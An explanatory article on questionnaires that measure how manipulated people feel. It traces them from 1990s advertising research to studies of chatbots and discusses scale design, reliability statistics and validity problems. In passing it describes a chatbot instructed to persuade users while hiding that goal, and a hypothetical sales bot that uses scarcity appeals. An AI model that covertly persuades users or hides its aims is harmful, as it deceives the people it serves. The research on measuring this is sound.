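# Questionnaires that measure how manipulated people feel by chatbots

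## How people judge a persuader, and how researchers ask them about it

Perceived manipulation is a person's rating of how much a message or conversation partner tried to manipulate them. Researchers collect these ratings with short questionnaires. Many of the questions derive from advertising and consumer research of the 1990s, when the persuasion came from commercials, printed advertisements or salespeople in shops. Since about 2023, researchers have put similar questions to people who have just talked with a chatbot. The chatbots in these studies run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to produce fluent replies.

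### Rating, code and instruction

Suppose a man asks a sports shop's chatbot whether the £60 running shoes are good enough for five kilometres a week. The chatbot says they are, adds that many beginners soon change to a cushioned pair at £110, and mentions that two of those pairs remain in his size. He buys the cushioned pair. When a researcher later asks him how far the chatbot tried to manipulate him, on a scale from 1 to 7, he picks 2 because he wanted advice and got some. A research assistant who reads the saved conversation finds appeals to scarcity and to what other customers do, both on her list of sales tactics, and labels the conversation manipulative. The chatbot's designer would describe it differently again. He wrote the chatbot's standing instruction, which is only to raise the average value of a sale and doesn't mention tactics.

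The customer reports how the exchange struck him, the assistant applies a rule to a text, and the designer knows what he asked the software to do, so all three can be honest and careful even if their answers differ. Since they could all use the word "manipulation", it helps to have separate names for what they produce: the user's rating, the transcript code (a label or score that a third party, human or model, gives to a recorded conversation) and the instruction.

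In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had a chatbot argue with 1,500 British adults, each time for one of 60 policies. They instructed it to win the user over to the policy and added, "Do NOT tell the user that your goal is to persuade them." A goal that the user does not know about is a hidden incentive. The point of the experiment was that some participants learned of the instruction beforehand. After the conversation, participants rated their agreement with the statement "My conversation partner tried to manipulate me" from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree").

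An instruction is imperfect evidence of what the chatbot went on to do, though. In five of the 1,500 conversations, the chatbot declined the persuader's role in its opening message and offered a neutral comparison instead. Anyone reading those five transcripts would notice this, but transcripts don't show what the user already knew, guessed or felt. The user knows these things but ordinarily cannot see the instruction.

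### The persuasion knowledge model

The questionnaires draw on a theory of what people do when someone tries to persuade them. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, argued that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics, and about how to cope with them. Earlier researchers had mostly studied how persuaders could design messages or win compliance. Wright was an exception. Nielsen, Bellger and Siems trace the model to his 1986 "schemer schema", an account of consumers' scepticism towards marketers. Friestad and Wright focused on the target, the person someone is trying to persuade, and treated the target as having goals too.

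Their steps are easiest to follow if the customer buys his running shoes from a human assistant in a shop instead of on the website. He has some knowledge of the topic, which here covers running shoes and his own modest mileage. He also has some knowledge of the persuader, since he knows that the assistant runs marathons and believes that the shop pays her a commission. Finally, he has persuasion knowledge, which Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe as consumers' literacy in common marketing tactics together with their assumptions about what marketers hope to accomplish with them. An example is his belief that sellers mention low stock to hurry people along. The assistant also has topic knowledge and persuasion knowledge, but her third kind of knowledge is about her target, the customer, who looks unsure and has mentioned a sore knee.

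She now says that only two pairs remain in his size. His response depends on whether he sees this as an attempt to persuade him, because people can use their persuasion knowledge only once they recognise such an attempt. *This is Advertising! Effects of Disclosing Television Brand Placement on Adolescents* applies this condition to products that advertisers place inside television programmes, where viewers may mistake the selling for entertainment and not recognise the attempt to persuade them. If the customer hears only a remark about stock, he weighs it against what he knows about shoes.

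Suppose instead that he has heard the same line in two other shops that afternoon. He now hears it as something sellers say to make people buy. Friestad and Wright call this a change of meaning, and it can happen with almost anything a persuader does. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* gives the example of puppies and babies in advertisements, which a viewer sees as a tactic once they know that advertisers use them to stir emotion. In *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater (2024) describe a case in which the tactic is leaving information out. A restaurant's page on the review site Yelp shows no sanitary inspection grade. A reader without the relevant persuasion knowledge assumes this is an oversight or a glitch, while a reader who has thought about why a business might omit its grade may suspect something nefarious.

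A customer who recognises a tactic can still ask whether it works and whether it is fair. *The influence of advertising on compulsive buying*, following Friestad and Wright, counts beliefs about both as persuasion knowledge, along with beliefs about one's own goals and ways of coping. The customer may think the remark about stock is effective and also fair, since he would want to know if the shoes were about to sell out. Or he may suspect that there are forty more pairs in the storeroom, and resent the remark. He can therefore agree that "she was trying to persuade me" but reject "she was trying to manipulate me". Scales of persuasion knowledge mostly measure whether people notice a tactic, whereas Campbell's 1995 scale of "inferences of manipulative intent" measures whether they think it is unfair.

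Friestad and Wright call the shopper's response coping, a word that sounds more defensive than they intend. He can say that he will think about it, ask the saleswoman to check the storeroom, or buy the shoes because he has decided that the sale suits them both. Gurney and colleagues describe people coping with openness when a business seems to be helping them towards their goals, and with scepticism when it seems to be putting its own goals first. So a person with a great deal of persuasion knowledge doesn't necessarily refuse. Some people do become more resistant, however. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* reports the argument that people may carry a negative response over from one case to the next, until they believe that all advertising is untruthful. Someone who believes this would presumably be inclined to distrust the shop's chatbot before using it.

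The customer may be wrong at any step. He may suspect the seller of lying when there really are only two pairs left, or thank her when she has lied to him. The model describes what people do with their beliefs about persuaders, whether or not those beliefs are true. *The asymmetrical force of persuasive knowledge across the positive–negative divide* concludes from this that the perception of a message matters more than its objective design. This isn't a flaw in a theory of how people buy things, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to use the customer's opinion as evidence about the seller.

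### From answers to a score

A self-report scale turns such an opinion into a number. It consists of one or more questions or statements, called items, which people usually answer on a scale from 1 to 7. If there is only one item, as with Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's sentence about manipulation, the answer is the score. If there are several, the researcher averages the answers, so that a misread word or an accidental answer affects the score less.

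Before averaging the answers, the researcher has to reverse the scores for any items worded in the opposite direction. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked how far people agreed with three statements about the campaign the chatbot spoke for: that its approach was acceptable, that the approach felt manipulative, and that campaigns should not operate like this. Agreeing with the first statement means approval, but agreeing with either of the other two means disapproval, so the researcher subtracts the answers to those two from 8, which turns a 3 into a 5 and a 7 into a 1. Somebody who answers 5, 3 and 2 ends up with 5, 5 and 6, and an acceptability score of about 5.3. Including statements in both directions also partly cancels out some people's tendency to agree with whatever they are shown.

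An average makes sense only if the items have something in common. The usual check is internal consistency, which researchers express as Cronbach's alpha. For a scale with *k* items,

alpha = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the summed score).

Alpha is 0 if the items are uncorrelated, because the variance of their sum is then just the sum of their variances, and 1 if each person gives the same answer to every item. The three items on the campaign have standard deviations of 1.59, 1.73 and 1.70, so their variances add up to about 8.4. The averaged score has a standard deviation of 1.41, and the sum is three times the average, so the variance of the sum is about 17.9. Alpha is then 1.5 × (1 − 8.4/17.9), or .80, the figure Rauchfleisch and Jungherr report.

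Alpha can be high simply because a scale has many items or because its items are near-synonyms. Ten items of equal variance that correlate with one another at only .30 give an alpha of .81. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured anger by asking whether people had felt irritated, angry, aggravated and annoyed, and those four items had an alpha of .95. Alpha can't be calculated for a single item because the formula would require dividing by zero.

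A high alpha also doesn't establish what the answers are about. Suppose the assistant in the shoe shop was simply rude. Customers who disliked her manner might agree with three well-matched statements about manipulation, and customers who didn't mind it might disagree with all three. Alpha would be excellent, but the scale would be measuring rudeness. Construct validity is the extent to which a scale measures the thing in its name rather than something related to it. No single statistic can establish this, so researchers have to collect several kinds of evidence. Scores should be higher where there is independent reason to think that the persuader used unfair means, and they should correlate with distrust without merely recording dislike. This is one reason to ask about related feelings in the same questionnaire, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did with warmth towards the chatbot, anger, and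 a sense of having been deceived.

Transcript codes need their own reliability check, called inter-coder agreement, in which two or more coders independently label the same conversations. Krippendorff's alpha (a different statistic from Cronbach's alpha) measures how much the coders agree beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The percentage of matching labels would overstate their reliability, because two coders who each label 90 per cent of conversations harmless at random would still agree on 82 per cent of them on average.

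### Why chatbot researchers ask the user

A researcher can analyse a printed advertisement once, because everyone sees the same text, but a chatbot adapts its replies to each user. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants all talked to the same chatbot, with the same instruction apart from the policy, but each conversation ran for two to six rounds and depended on what the participant typed, so the experiment produced 1,500 different texts. Outside an experiment, a researcher may have no text to analyse, because the conversation is private and only the user and the company that runs the chatbot have a copy.

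Conversation also makes people think about intentions. Listeners use what a speaker chose to say, and chose to leave out, to work out what the speaker did not state. Linguists call this pragmatic inference. In an example from Gurney and colleagues, a restaurant announces that nobody saw rats in its kitchen on three days last week, and listeners infer that somebody saw them on the other four. People also do this with machines. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions, and was surprised that many users credited it with a mind. Gurney and colleagues therefore argue that a conversation with a machine may call up different persuasion knowledge than a printed page with the same content. If they are right, people who use a chatbot are often already forming a view of its purposes, and researchers can learn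 that view by asking them.

The feeling itself is harder to measure without asking the person. A coder can count appeals to scarcity, but only the man with the running shoes can report whether he felt hurried. Consumer researchers already had questions about this. Adapting them to chatbots means at least replacing "advertisement" or "salesperson" with another noun, and choosing that noun takes some thought, because a chatbot earns no commission and speaks for a person or company with an interest in the outcome. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about both the "conversation partner" and the campaign it spoke for.

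## Inferences of manipulative intent

Some of the tactics advertisers use to get attention make people suspicious. Campbell called this a potential risk to advertising in her Stanford doctoral dissertation, *Perceived manipulative intent* (1991). Her 1995 article in the *Journal of Consumer Psychology*, *When Attention-Getting Advertising Tactics Elicit Consumer Inferences of Manipulative Intent*, gives an account of how the suspicion arises and a six-item scale for measuring it. Almost every later study of how consumers perceive manipulation has relied on her concept, according to *Multidimensional Perception of Manipulation Scale Validation and Its Impact on Satisfaction* (Berthiaume, Rajaobelina and Ricard, 2024).

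### Benefits and investments

Campbell defined inferences of manipulative intent as inferences "that the advertiser is attempting to persuade by inappropriate, unfair, or manipulative means". Under this definition, a viewer only has to believe that the advertiser intends to persuade and judge that the means fit at least one of the three adjectives. So a viewer can draw the inference about an advertiser who never meant to treat anybody unfairly. The concept's name suggests a stronger belief, that the advertiser set out to manipulate.

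Viewers cannot observe an advertiser's purpose, so they have to infer it. Berthiaume and colleagues connect this with attribution theory, which studies how people explain one another's behaviour. They credit Brown (1990) with the point that such inferences about sellers can be wrong.

In Campbell's account, viewers infer manipulative intent by comparing four things: what they put into watching an advertisement, what they get out of it, what the advertiser put in and what the advertiser gets out. Attention-getting tactics may create an imbalance because they take the viewer's attention before giving anything back. Marketers call one group of these tactics "borrowed interest". An interview in CU Connections, a University of Colorado publication, gives the example of the American football player Peyton Manning, who appeared in advertising for the pizza chain Papa John's. People who care about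 Manning pay more attention to the pizza than they otherwise would.

A commercial might open on a baby crying alone in the back of a car at night. After 25 seconds the name of a tyre company appears, and the commercial ends. The viewer has invested attention and some worry but has learned nothing about tyres. The company has held her close attention for 25 seconds, which it could hardly have done by talking about rubber. If she notices this, she may conclude that the company used the baby to manipulate her. If the commercial also showed how the tyres brake on a wet road, the baby would attract just as much interest, but the viewer would get some useful information in return. On the account in Campbell's 1995 article, subtitled *The Importance of Balancing Benefits and Investments*, she should then be less inclined to think that anyone has manipulated her.

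This account plausibly explains what makes people suspicious, but it doesn't fully justify the suspicion, because an exchange can be unequal without any unfair intention. The tyre company may simply have made a poor commercial. To infer manipulative intent, viewers must also believe that the company chose the baby because it would take more from them than it gave. The account also leaves out persuaders who give good value. A seller who flatters a customer into buying excellent shoes at a fair price has upset no balance, but the customer might still object to the flattery if he saw through it.

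Campbell also found that the more manipulative intent people inferred, the less an advertisement persuaded them. Jansen (2021), in *Differences in Persuasion Knowledge and Persuasion*, contrasts this with a study by Aguirre-Rodriguez (2013) that compared two ways of saying an offer was running out. One version gave popular demand as the reason and mentioned that over 500,000 people had already responded, while the other gave limited supply and restricted the coupons to 500 households in each postal district. The demand version led people to infer more manipulative intent, but it also had more influence on their intention to buy. People can evidently suspect an advertiser and still want the product, so a high score doesn't mean the persuasion failed.

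### The six items

Jansen's bachelor's thesis at Radboud University in the Netherlands includes all six of Campbell's items in its questionnaire. The item closest to the scale's name is "The advertiser tried to manipulate the audience in ways that I don't like." It explicitly describes an attempt to manipulate, but "in ways that I don't like" adds a condition. A person who thinks the advertiser manipulated the audience but doesn't mind therefore has no obvious answer.

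Three items concern acceptability or fairness. "The way this ad tries to persuade people seems acceptable to me" presupposes an intention to persuade, which is reasonable for an advertisement, so respondents judge only whether they approve. "This ad was fair in what was said and shown" is about the content, and respondents might answer it by considering whether the claims were true. The last item is a seven-point scale from "fair" to "unfair". None of the three mentions manipulation, and together they make up half of the average.

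The other two items concern annoyance as well as manipulation. In one, the viewer was annoyed because the advertiser seemed to be trying to "inappropriately manage or control" the audience. Agreeing means accepting that one was annoyed, that the advertiser was trying to control people, that this was inappropriate and that it caused the annoyance. A person who disagrees may be rejecting any of these. In the other item, which is worded in the opposite direction, the viewer didn't mind the advertisement, and the advertiser was persuasive without being "excessively manipulative". Survey researchers call such items double-barrelled because they combine two questions but allow only one answer. The word "excessively" also implies that moderate manipulation is acceptable.

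Three of the six items mention an intent to manipulate or control, and each combines it with the respondent's reaction (dislike, annoyance or not minding). No item covers only whether the advertiser was trying to manipulate people.

The answers to the items are nevertheless well correlated. In Jansen's sample of 230 people, Cronbach's alpha was .88, which for six items of equal variance corresponds to an average correlation of about .55 between items. Berthiaume and colleagues describe the concept as unidimensional, meaning that all the items should reflect a single underlying judgement. This is reasonable for most advertisements, since people tend to be annoyed by what they think is unfair. But if every unfair advertisement in a study is also irritating, neither alpha nor factor analysis (the usual test of how many dimensions a scale has) can separate unfairness from irritation.

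A smaller problem is that a high total in Jansen's thesis means people inferred little manipulative intent. The answer options run from 1 ("completely agree") to 7 ("completely disagree"), so the total has this direction only if one reverses four of the six answers and leaves the items on manipulation and annoyance unchanged. The thesis reports that Dutch participants, who were less suspicious than the Vietnamese, had "a higher score of IMI". The figures below are subtracted from 8, so a higher number means more suspicion.

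Jansen recruited 115 Dutch and 115 Vietnamese participants online and showed each of them one of three advertisements for orange juice. One used scarcity, one used reciprocity (the feeling that one ought to return a favour) and one used neither. The neutral advertisement scored 2.63 on average, against 3.28 for scarcity and 3.26 for reciprocity. This is some evidence that the scale works, because recognisable sales tactics raised the score. However, the gap between the nationalities was larger than the gap between the advertisements. Vietnamese participants scored the neutral advertisement higher (2.91) than Dutch participants scored the scarcity advertisement (2.75).

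Jansen attributes the gap to culture, but it could also come from the translations or from different habits in using a seven-point scale. Translators checked the items by translating them back into English, which catches errors of meaning but can't show that a 3 in Dutch expresses the same degree of suspicion as a 3 in Vietnamese. Jansen also removed some cases after collecting the data, to even out the groups and the distribution of scores, so the exact figures deserve caution. The experiment doesn't support the idea of a fixed score above which an advertisement counts as manipulative.

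### Three advertisements

To work out what the scale measures, it is more useful to imagine advertisements that are unfair, manipulative or irritating, but not all three, because advertisements with all three qualities can't show which of them the scale measures.

The first example is an open but unfair appeal to guilt. A company that sells ready meals shows a child eating alone and tells working mothers that they owe the child something better. Any mother who sees the advertisement knows it is meant to make her feel guilty. The second is a hidden but harmless nudge. A canteen puts salad at the top of a poster of the day's dishes because its manager believes that people often choose whatever they read first, and a customer orders the salad without thinking about the poster. In the third, a furniture shop shouts its correct prices and opening hours four times over a bad jingle.

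The table gives illustrative answers that a reasonable person might choose in each case, reversed where necessary. They do not come from a survey.

| Item | What it is about | Guilt appeal | Hidden nudge | Irritating but honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The way the ad persuades is acceptable (reversed) | Acceptability | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| The advertiser tried to manipulate the audience in ways I don't like | Intent, dislike | 6 | 1 | 2 |
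| Annoyed because the advertiser seemed to be trying to control the audience | Annoyance, intent, appropriateness | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Didn't mind the ad, which was not excessively manipulative (reversed) | Annoyance, intent | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Fair in what was said and shown (reversed) | Fairness | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Fair or unfair | Fairness | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| **Average** | | **5.5** | **1.5** | **3.5** |

The guilt appeal gets a high score, as it should under Campbell's definition, because the mother thinks the company is using unfair means. Whether the score also fits the scale's name depends on how manipulation is defined. Berthiaume and colleagues collect several definitions. Van Dijk (2006) defines it as illegitimate influence against the best interests of the person influenced, and the ready-meal company may well meet that definition. Spencer (2020) requires the mechanism of influence to be hidden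 from the person, and it hardly seems hidden from the mother, who understands perfectly well what the company is doing. Her score of 5.5 is therefore good evidence that she objects to the advertisement, but it is no evidence that the company concealed anything.

The low score for the poster is correct in one sense, because the scale is supposed to measure inferences and the customer has made none. Then a friend tells her why the salad was at the top. She laughs and says, "So they manipulated me. Good for them, I should eat more salad." She has concluded that the canteen used manipulative means, which is enough to meet Campbell's definition. But she finds the poster acceptable and fair, it hasn't annoyed her, and it hasn't manipulated her in a way that she dislikes. Her answers may hardly change, so the scale can give about the same score to somebody who hasn't noticed the manipulation as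 to somebody who has and doesn't object.

The furniture shop should score close to 1, because its advertisement was loud but truthful. It scores 3.5, higher than the scarcity advertisement in Jansen's experiment, mostly because the viewer disliked the advertisement and the scale can't record that he disliked it for its jingle. A more literal viewer would answer the annoyance item with a 1, because he was annoyed for a different reason than the one the item gives, and his average would be about 2.8. The two viewers have the same opinion of the shop, yet their scores differ by about 0.67, as much as the scores for Jansen's scarcity and neutral advertisements.

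The scale works best as a measure of how much people object to the way someone persuades. That was probably what an advertiser in 1995 needed. A company that wants to know whether a tactic will drive customers away can use a score that combines unfairness and irritation, because both have that effect. The combined score is less useful to a researcher who wants to know what people believe about the persuader's intentions.

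Jansen reports that suspicion goes with less persuasion: in both countries, people who inferred less manipulative intent liked the advertisement better and were more willing to buy the juice. But some of the correlation with liking comes from asking people nearly the same question twice. Jansen measured liking by asking whether the advertisement was pleasant, good and nice, and two of Campbell's items are about whether it annoyed people or whether they minded it. The correlation with willingness to buy is less affected by this overlap.

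### Guilt appeals and shops

Consumer researchers soon applied the idea of inferred manipulative intent to guilt appeals, where unfairness and anger are especially hard to separate. In *Guilt Appeals in Advertising*, Coulter and Pinto showed 60 working mothers advertisements with different levels of guilt appeal. Moderate appeals made the mothers feel guiltier than weak or strong ones. Anger helped to explain how the level of guilt appeal affected their attitudes. A mother might be angry because she has concluded that the company is exploiting her, or she might resent a stranger's remarks about her children and decide afterwards that the company must be manipulative. Campbell's scale would give a high score in both cases, because anger directly raises ratings on the annoyance items.

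Cotte, Coulter and Moore (2005), in *Enhancing or disrupting guilt*, considered perceived manipulative intent alongside the credibility of the advertisement. Berthiaume and colleagues cite their work as evidence that people who see an advertiser's intentions as manipulative think worse of both the advertisement and the brand. Campbell's items were written for advertisements, so they apply to advertisements that appeal to guilt without rewording. But the item "fair in what was said and shown" overlaps with credibility, because someone who doubts an advertisement's claims has a reason to deny that it was fair, whatever she thinks of the attempt to make her feel guilty. A study that treats credibility and manipulative intent as separate influences therefore needs evidence that this item measures manipulative intent.

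Adapting the questionnaire to shops required more rewriting. In *When atmospherics lead to inferences of manipulative intent*, Lunardo and Mbengue (2013) studied store atmosphere, which includes music, scent and layout. They proposed that when the atmosphere doesn't fit the store, customers infer manipulative intent, then doubt the retailer's integrity and like both the atmosphere and the retailer less. For example, chandeliers and a string quartet in a discount grocer might make customers suspect that the store is trying to manipulate them.

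The store version replaces "ad" with "atmosphere" and, in most places, "advertiser" with "retailer". In the wording that Berthiaume and colleagues give, the item closest to the scale's name now reads, "The atmosphere tries to manipulate the customers in ways that I don't like." An atmosphere has no intentions, and although customers presumably understand that the retailer is behind it, they no longer have to think about anybody's intentions to answer. A customer who merely finds the music oppressive could agree. The annoyance item has also changed, from a report that the customer was annoyed to a prediction that he "would be".

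Lunardo and Mbengue also changed the definition. Berthiaume and colleagues quote it as the inference "that the retailer is attempting to persuade through an incongruent atmosphere". This version drops unfairness and adds incongruity, which Lunardo and Mbengue propose as a cause of the inference. Taken literally, it makes their hypothesis that incongruity causes the inference partly true by definition, because noticing that the atmosphere doesn't fit the store is already part of inferring manipulative intent. The items don't mention incongruity, so a study that uses them can still test the hypothesis. Lunardo and Saintives (2015), in *Consumer's Inferences of Manipulative Intent in the Store Environment*, come close to the same problem when they examine the effect of perceived appropriateness on the inference, since Campbell's definition already includes "inappropriate" means.

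The number of items is also uncertain. Berthiaume and colleagues list six for the store version in their text but three in their table of related scales. If three items correlate as strongly as Jansen's six did, alpha falls from .88 to about .79, which most researchers would still accept. Using three items could affect what the scale measures much more than its reliability, depending on which three remain. For example, the items on acceptability and fairness alone would form a consistent scale, but respondents could answer them without considering whether the retailer was manipulating anyone.

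Berthiaume and colleagues thought the adapted items were not good enough for shops, for almost the opposite reason to the one the furniture advertisement suggests. They object that Campbell's scale mostly assesses what is acceptable, includes no emotion except frustration or irritation, and leaves out behaviour, such as buying things one didn't need. They therefore built a new scale, starting with interviews of 20 French and Canadian consumers about a recent visit to a shop, such as a product tasting or a walk along the fixed route through IKEA. The interviewers asked people whether they had felt exploited, controlled or manipulated only after they had described the visit in their own way, whereas Campbell's items present the idea of manipulation to people who may not have thought of it.

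After a pretest, Berthiaume and colleagues collected answers from 225 consumers and arrived at 13 items in three groups. The cognitive items cover what customers noticed and thought about, the behavioural items cover whether they believe they acted under the merchant's influence rather than freely, and the affective items cover the bad feelings that came with it. They report good reliability and validity for the new questionnaire, but these results don't validate the six store items that came before it.

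Separating the groups is an improvement because a researcher can see whether a high total comes from what customers thought or from how they felt. It is debatable whether bad feelings belong in the total. Berthiaume and colleagues include them because people experience emotions during or after manipulation. But the emotions could be a consequence of perceiving manipulation rather than part of it, since the customer who laughed about the salad perceived manipulation and felt fine.

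This choice affects the evidence they offer. To check validity, they tested whether perceived manipulation affects satisfaction with the visit, and found an effect, specifically of the cognitive and affective items. The affective result adds little, because customers who report bad feelings about a visit are bound to be less satisfied with it. The cognitive result is more informative, because customers can notice a merchant's tactics and still enjoy the visit. Even so, satisfaction can only confirm that perceiving manipulation is unpleasant, since customers who are manipulated skilfully may leave delighted.

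## Noticing persuasion and objecting to it

Campbell's scale measures how much people object to the way someone persuades them. Many other researchers say they measure persuasion knowledge, a much looser term that may refer to how shrewd people think they are in general, whether they noticed that a particular message was meant to persuade them, or whether they disapproved of that message. Health researchers use a scale that measures whether people felt a message threatened their freedom to choose, and one of its items is about manipulation.

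The same person can score high on one of these scales and low on another. Suppose a woman's doctor recommends a health chatbot, and its first message says that its goal is to get her walking for half an hour a day. She knows the chatbot is meant to persuade her, and she is glad of the help. She would probably give nearly opposite answers when asked whether she noticed the persuasion and whether she minded it.

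### Lasting traits

Some questionnaires don't mention any particular message. Bearden, Hardesty and Rose published a set of scales of consumer self-confidence in 2001, including one on persuasion knowledge. Its items cover, for example, whether people can tell when an offer has strings attached and whether they see through sales gimmicks. A researcher would expect the same people to give similar answers a month later. Psychologists call a lasting characteristic like this a trait or a disposition.

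The scale records people's confidence in their knowledge, which may be misplaced. Someone who is easily fooled may be sure he never is, partly because he hasn't found out about the times he was. Researchers therefore distinguish subjective persuasion knowledge (what people think they know) from objective persuasion knowledge, which can only be measured by a test with right and wrong answers.

Obermiller and Spangenberg's 1998 scale measures another trait, scepticism towards advertising, which they define as a tendency to disbelieve its claims. Its nine items are about whether advertising is generally truthful and informative, so researchers reverse the answers to score scepticism. Shrewdness and scepticism don't have to go together, since someone can know the tactics well and still think most advertisements are true, or disbelieve them all without being able to name a tactic.

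Traits can help explain why two people react differently to the same chatbot. *A closer investigation of dispositional persuasion knowledge of sponsored content* (2024), for example, assumes that people with little persuasion knowledge are vulnerable and examines which personal characteristics are associated with that knowledge. But researchers can learn very little about a chatbot from trait scores. If they randomly assign people to an honest chatbot or a deceitful one, the two groups should have about the same trait scores, because a short conversation is unlikely to change how people see themselves as shoppers.

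### One message at a time

In a situational measure, people answer questions about a message they have just seen or a conversation they have just had. The items can measure recognition, such as "The chatbot was trying to persuade me to exercise." They can also measure critical evaluation, often on seven-point scales between pairs of words such as "dishonest" and "honest" or "unacceptable" and "acceptable". Most of Campbell's items measure evaluation.

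A recognition question usually has a correct answer. The doctor's chatbot has told the woman its goal, so she would be wrong to deny that it is trying to persuade her. Whether its methods are acceptable is a matter of opinion, and two well-informed users could disagree. A researcher can therefore score answers about recognition as right or wrong, but not answers about acceptability.

Researchers can easily give the two kinds of question the same name, because they have no agreed way of measuring persuasion knowledge. Ham, Nelson and Das reviewed measures published in advertising and related journals between 1994 and 2014 and found no standard one. There were reliable and valid scales for traits, but researchers had mostly invented or modified the situational measures to suit the case they were studying. Most measures were subjective, and most studies looked only at short-term effects. Ham,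 Nelson and Das also identified aspects of persuasion knowledge that still needed reliable scales, including how appropriate people find a tactic, how well they think it works and what they do to cope with it.

In *Reklám és meggyőzési tudatosság*, a Hungarian review of publications from 2015 to 2020, Buvár (2021) counts 3,582 works on Google Scholar that cite Friestad and Wright's article, up from 1,405 in September 2014. When two of these works report that something "increased persuasion knowledge", a reader has to check each questionnaire's items to find out whether more people noticed the persuasion or more people disliked it.

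### Scales for sponsored content

In 2018 Sophie Boerman and three colleagues published the Persuasion Knowledge Scales of Sponsored Content, a set of standard measures. Sponsored content is advertising that a company pays to place in other media, such as a television programme, a video game or a blog. The scales divide persuasion knowledge into nine components. Six are conceptual, meaning they concern what people know and understand, and three are evaluative.

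| Component | What the questions ask | Items | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Whether each of three examples contains advertising | 3 | not reported |
| Selling and persuasive intent | Why brands appear, for example to "sell products" | 6 | .89 |
| Commercial source | Whether the brand pays to appear | 1 | none (single item) |
| Persuasive tactics | How brands try to influence people, for example by hiding the commercial purpose | 5 | .76 |
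| Economic model | Whether the programme, game or blog would cost more without the brand's money | 4 | .72 |
| Effectiveness | Whether seeing brands influences oneself, and whether it influences others | 5 + 5 | .89 and .91 |
| Scepticism | Dishonest or honest | 5 | .95 |
| Appropriateness | Unacceptable or acceptable | 7 | .95 |
| Liking | Irritating or pleasant | 6 | .91 |

Boerman's group began with items from earlier studies, mostly ones that Ham, Nelson and Das had collected. Eleven communication researchers and graduate students commented on a first draft, and the group then tested revised versions on 62 students and on another 100. This left 76 items. In the main survey, 614 adults answered them online, each about one of the three media. The group used the results to cut the questionnaire to 47 items. Five weeks later, 293 of the participants answered the questions again.

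Recognition was the hardest component to measure. The group first asked people whether they had ever seen advertising in, for example, a video game. Seventy-seven per cent said yes, but when asked to describe it, only 43 per cent correctly described sponsored content. Many described ordinary commercials or banners. The group therefore replaced the general question with a short test. Participants saw three clips or blog posts: one with no brand, one with a prominent brand and one with a subtle brand. On average, 92 per cent correctly said that the example without a brand contained no advertising, 82 per cent recognised the prominent placement and 62 per cent recognised the subtle one.

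A drawback of the test is that asking people whether they noticed any persuasion may make them better at noticing it. When people retook the test five weeks later, the average score had risen from 2.34 to 2.60 out of 3. The two scores correlated at only .46, while the correlations for the other components were all above .57. The group suggests that people had learned from seeing the same examples and answering questions about advertising.

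The survey also supports the distinction between understanding and disapproval. Scepticism, appropriateness and liking correlated strongly and fitted a single evaluative dimension. The conceptual components did not fit a single dimension, so the group recommends treating them as separate kinds of knowledge. People who were more sceptical of advertising in general judged sponsored content more harshly (correlations of .44 to .48), but they understood it slightly less well, scoring lower on most of the conceptual components (−.13 to −.18).

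Similarly, people who disapproved of sponsored content tended to avoid advertising (correlations of .27 to .37), but understanding such content was almost unrelated to avoidance. The exception was the belief that seeing brands influences oneself, which correlated moderately with avoidance. These results fit well with Friestad and Wright's argument that knowledgeable people don't necessarily resist persuasion.

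The three evaluative scales may be close partly because they all use pairs of opposite words after nearly the same opening phrase. But most of the conceptual scales also share a format (people rate their agreement with statements), and they didn't cluster in the same way, so format is probably not the main explanation. A more serious problem is that the scores for intent and tactics count only agreement with correct statements. The original questionnaire also included incorrect statements, such as that brands appear in order to entertain people, but the final scores leave them out, so a participant who agrees with everything is scored as highly knowledgeable.

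The names of the evaluative scales can also mislead, since a high score for "appropriateness" means that a person finds sponsored content inappropriate, and a high score for "liking" means dislike. All nine components concern sponsored content in general, so they measure traits, although narrower ones than Bearden and colleagues' scale does. The group suggests that researchers can make the items situational by naming a particular brand and programme. This is reasonable, but the reliabilities in the table are for the general version.

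### Threat to freedom

Health campaigns, such as posters urging smokers to quit, rarely hide their purpose. Health researchers have therefore worried less about whether people notice the persuasion than about whether it annoys them into doing the opposite, a reaction they call reactance. Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people who feel someone is restricting their freedom become motivated to restore it. He thought of reactance as a hypothetical state that researchers could not measure directly.

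Dillard and Shen developed a way to measure reactance in 2005. They separated the perceived threat to freedom from the reactance that follows, which they treated as a combination of anger and negative thoughts. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video* includes their four items on threat. People rate whether the message "threatened my freedom to choose", tried to make a decision for them, or tried to pressure them. The fourth item is "The message tried to manipulate me."

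The manipulation item is almost word for word what Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about their chatbot, but here it makes up only a quarter of a threat score. If a user strongly agrees that a chatbot tried to manipulate her (7) but felt no pressure and no loss of freedom (1 on each of the other three items), her threat score is 2.5, well below the midpoint. A chatbot that openly orders her to put her shoes on and go out might get 6 for freedom, 7 for decision, 7 for pressure and only 2 for manipulation, an average of 5.5. The scale detects bossiness better than manipulation, which suits public health posters because they are more likely to be bossy than manipulative.

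Later studies have changed the balance between the items. *When Visual Communication Backfires*, an experiment with campaign images, used only three of them to spare participants some effort. The shorter scale was consistent, with an alpha of .92, but it left out the item about freedom to choose, so the score for "perceived threat to freedom" came from three items that don't contain the word "freedom". Manipulation now accounted for a third of the score. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* kept four items and reports an average of 2.18 on a scale from 1 to 5, with an alpha of .87.

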